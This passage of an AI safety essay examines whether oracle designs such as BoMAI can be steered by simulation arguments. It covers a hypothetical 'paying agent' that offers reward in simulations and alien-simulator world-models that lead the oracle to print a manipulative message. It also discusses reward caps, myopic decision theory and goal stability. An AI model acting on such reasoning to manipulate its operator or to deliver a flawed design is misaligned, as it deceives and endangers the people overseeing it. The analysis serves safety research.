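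Cohen accepted that a world-model could take the reward from a randomly chosen instance of the algorithm. But extra executions can happen only after someone leaves the room, so this model makes the episode's reward depend on events outside it, as the hypothesis about the tampered memory cell does. In the published paper, the penalty on memory is meant to exclude such models. Cohen added that BoMAI would reject the random-instance model if two instances ever received different rewards or observations.

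Suppose the office machine has one replica, and the two receive different scores in ten episodes. A model that predicts the office score gets all ten right, while a model that picks an instance at random gives each office score a probability of 1/2. The random-instance model's odds relative to the other model therefore fall by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But the paying agent's first simulation happens only after the office run has printed its answer, so BoMAI has no earlier differences to learn from.

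The published theorem also assumes that, when BoMAI starts, the true environment is among the world-models it considers and nobody has tampered with the computer. The memory assumption depends on how Cohen and colleagues build their world-models. Between episodes, a model can use unlimited memory to work out what has happened outside, so during an episode it can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen.

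But if BoMAI is really in a simulation, the "true environment" in the theorem is the simulation, so the designers can't rely on the theorem to show that BoMAI will plan for the office.

Wei Dai described how a simulation could become the most probable model even for an oracle that is actually in the office. If exact physics takes too long to compute, the most probable model might be a simpler world in which an alien superintelligence has found shortcuts for predicting the operator. The superintelligence would predict accurately until BoMAI relied on its predictions, then make a false one that led BoMAI to print a message that manipulated the operator. Cohen gave this comment the largest prize in the discussion, $120.

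Cohen answered that every model of this kind has a counterpart that uses the same shortcuts without the betrayal, and so needs less computation. Wei Dai replied that the model with the aliens might still have a shorter description, and the draft's prior favoured models with short descriptions as well as fast ones. The published version penalises memory use instead of time. This strengthens Cohen's answer, because with β close enough to 0, saving a single memory cell outweighs any given difference in description length. But the theorem doesn't give designers a value of β that is close enough.

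Another reply was that a model loses probability every time it makes a false prediction, so the aliens can cause trouble only a finite number of times. But one time may be enough if the model falsely predicts a reward of 1 for printing the paying agent's design. By the time BoMAI learned that the reward hadn't come, the engineer would have the design.

There is still an argument for using a single model. Cohen would bet that if BoMAI averaged over all its models, simulators with a combined probability of 1/10 or even 1/50 could take over. If BoMAI uses only the most probable model, the simulators' probabilities aren't added together. But the probabilities of the office models aren't added together either. Suppose BoMAI has ten models of the office, which differ only in how strict the engineer is, with a probability of 6% each, and one model of a simulation with 40%. BoMAI would plan for the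 simulation, even though the office is more likely overall, at 60%.

### Caps and averages

If designers can't settle which runs count, they might at least limit how much the extra runs are worth. If they cap the total at 1, or use an average instead, the paying agent's chance of paying has to be above 0.5, no matter how many simulations it promises.

These limits also protect against small mistakes in specifying the objective. Without a cap, if the paying agent is certain to run its 99 simulations, an oracle that puts 99% weight on the original-run reading and 1% on the total reading will choose the agent's design. With the total capped at 1, that oracle values the agent's design at only 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.802, so it chooses the sound design.

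Neither limit affects an oracle with the own-run reading. Its objective covers one run, whose reward is at most 1, so it still prints the paying agent's design if its credence in being simulated is above 1/11. The engineer can raise this threshold by scoring the sound design higher. If she gives it 1 and the paying agent's design 0.8, printing the paying agent's design loses the oracle 0.2 if it is in the office and gains it 1 if it is in a simulation, so the threshold is 0.2/1.2, or 1/6. If she recognises the paying agent's design and gives it 0, the threshold rises to 1/2, the highest she can make it with rewards between 0 and 1.

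*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives a more general reason to be generous, using the example of a hungry dog. The dog works harder for its trainer as long as obeying seems the best way to get food, but it is less inclined to help when it is out of sight or there is spilled food nearby. The reward offered in the other agent's simulations is like the spilled food, and an oracle that has already received full reward from the engineer has less reason to pursue it.

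But an oracle that gets 1 for any acceptable design has no reason to look for an excellent one. And if the engineer also gives 1 to the paying agent's design because she can't see what is wrong with it, both designs reach the cap and the oracle has no reason to prefer either. Redwood Research points out another drawback. If an AI is easy to satisfy, other AIs or people trying to take power can easily win it over too.

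A cap also has to be part of the objective, because the rewards arrive on different machines and no single counter adds them up. BoMAI's designers could write the cap into its formula. Training would have to give a language model the goal "the total over matching runs, up to 1", and ordinary scores can't distinguish that goal from the other possible goals.

### Would a fixed reading last?

Armstrong says that his rule is not a good decision theory and is not stable under self-improvement. An oracle that follows it does badly in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor puts £1,000,000 in a closed box only if it predicts that you will leave behind an open box containing £1,000. The oracle takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is already inside, and gets £1,000. But if it could replace itself before the prediction with an agent that leaves the open box, it would do so,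 because that would cause the predictor to put in the million. Armstrong concludes that designers will always have to make sure the rule is still present in the oracle and that no optimisation process, inside the oracle or outside it, has removed it.

Xu and Hubinger meet the same difficulty in *Open Problems with Myopia*. They want a limited decision theory whose users

- always defect against copies of themselves;
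- always try to cheat on deals with distant agents, and can't commit themselves in advance;
- never reason about which of several agents they might be;
- never pay in counterfactual mugging;
- never turn themselves into a different kind of agent, or create one.

Causal decision theory meets the first, second and fourth requirements, and perhaps the third. It fails the fifth, because causal reasoners do worse than their rivals on many problems and so have a reason to change.

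One reader disliked the idea of relying on our ability to keep very capable AIs stupid in a few respects. Another replied that such an agent need not be stupid by its own standards, since it might think that agents that make deals with distant copies give up utility for nothing. A later commenter went through the list for reward-seeking models trained by current methods. They expected training to encourage the first and fourth properties, given suitable training environments, but saw little or no pressure against reasoning about simulations. They thought the fifth would be hard to guarantee, because long-term values seem likely to prevail when a model reasons at length.

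BoMAI may be an exception. In the discussion of Cohen's draft, a commenter raised the instability of causal reasoning. The reply was that BoMAI cares only about the current episode, and the operator can't build a different agent for it without leaving the room, which ends the episode. Cohen added, with some hesitation, that a causal reasoner has no reason to change if its policy affects the world only through the actions it takes. That condition fails if someone outside predicts the policy by simulating it, as the supplier does.

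An AI may keep a goal longer than it keeps a decision rule. Suppose an oracle with the original-run reading could rewrite its objective to count all matching runs. It would judge the change by the engineer's score. It would foresee that the change would lead it to print the paying agent's design and get 0.8 instead of 0.9, so it would leave its objective alone. Armstrong's rule is unstable because an agent can serve its existing goal better by dropping the rule. An original-run goal doesn't have that weakness, but this only helps if the oracle has a definite goal and protects it.

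A trained model may have neither. Redwood Research warns that once a model is in use, seeking reward may stop making sense to it, and it may then start to reflect on its goals, with unpredictable results. *The Artificial Self* describes AI identity as still open to shaping, though perhaps not for long. The forces shaping it include users' and developers' convenience, demands for capability, and selection for the ability to persist and spread. Developers can also undo a fix themselves. Meinke points out that when developers train a model to hand tasks to copies of itself, or to stay coherent after its context is condensed, they give it an incentive to identify with its other instances. If the haulage firm's developers fixed the original-run reading in March and added this kind of training in June, they would have to check the reading again.
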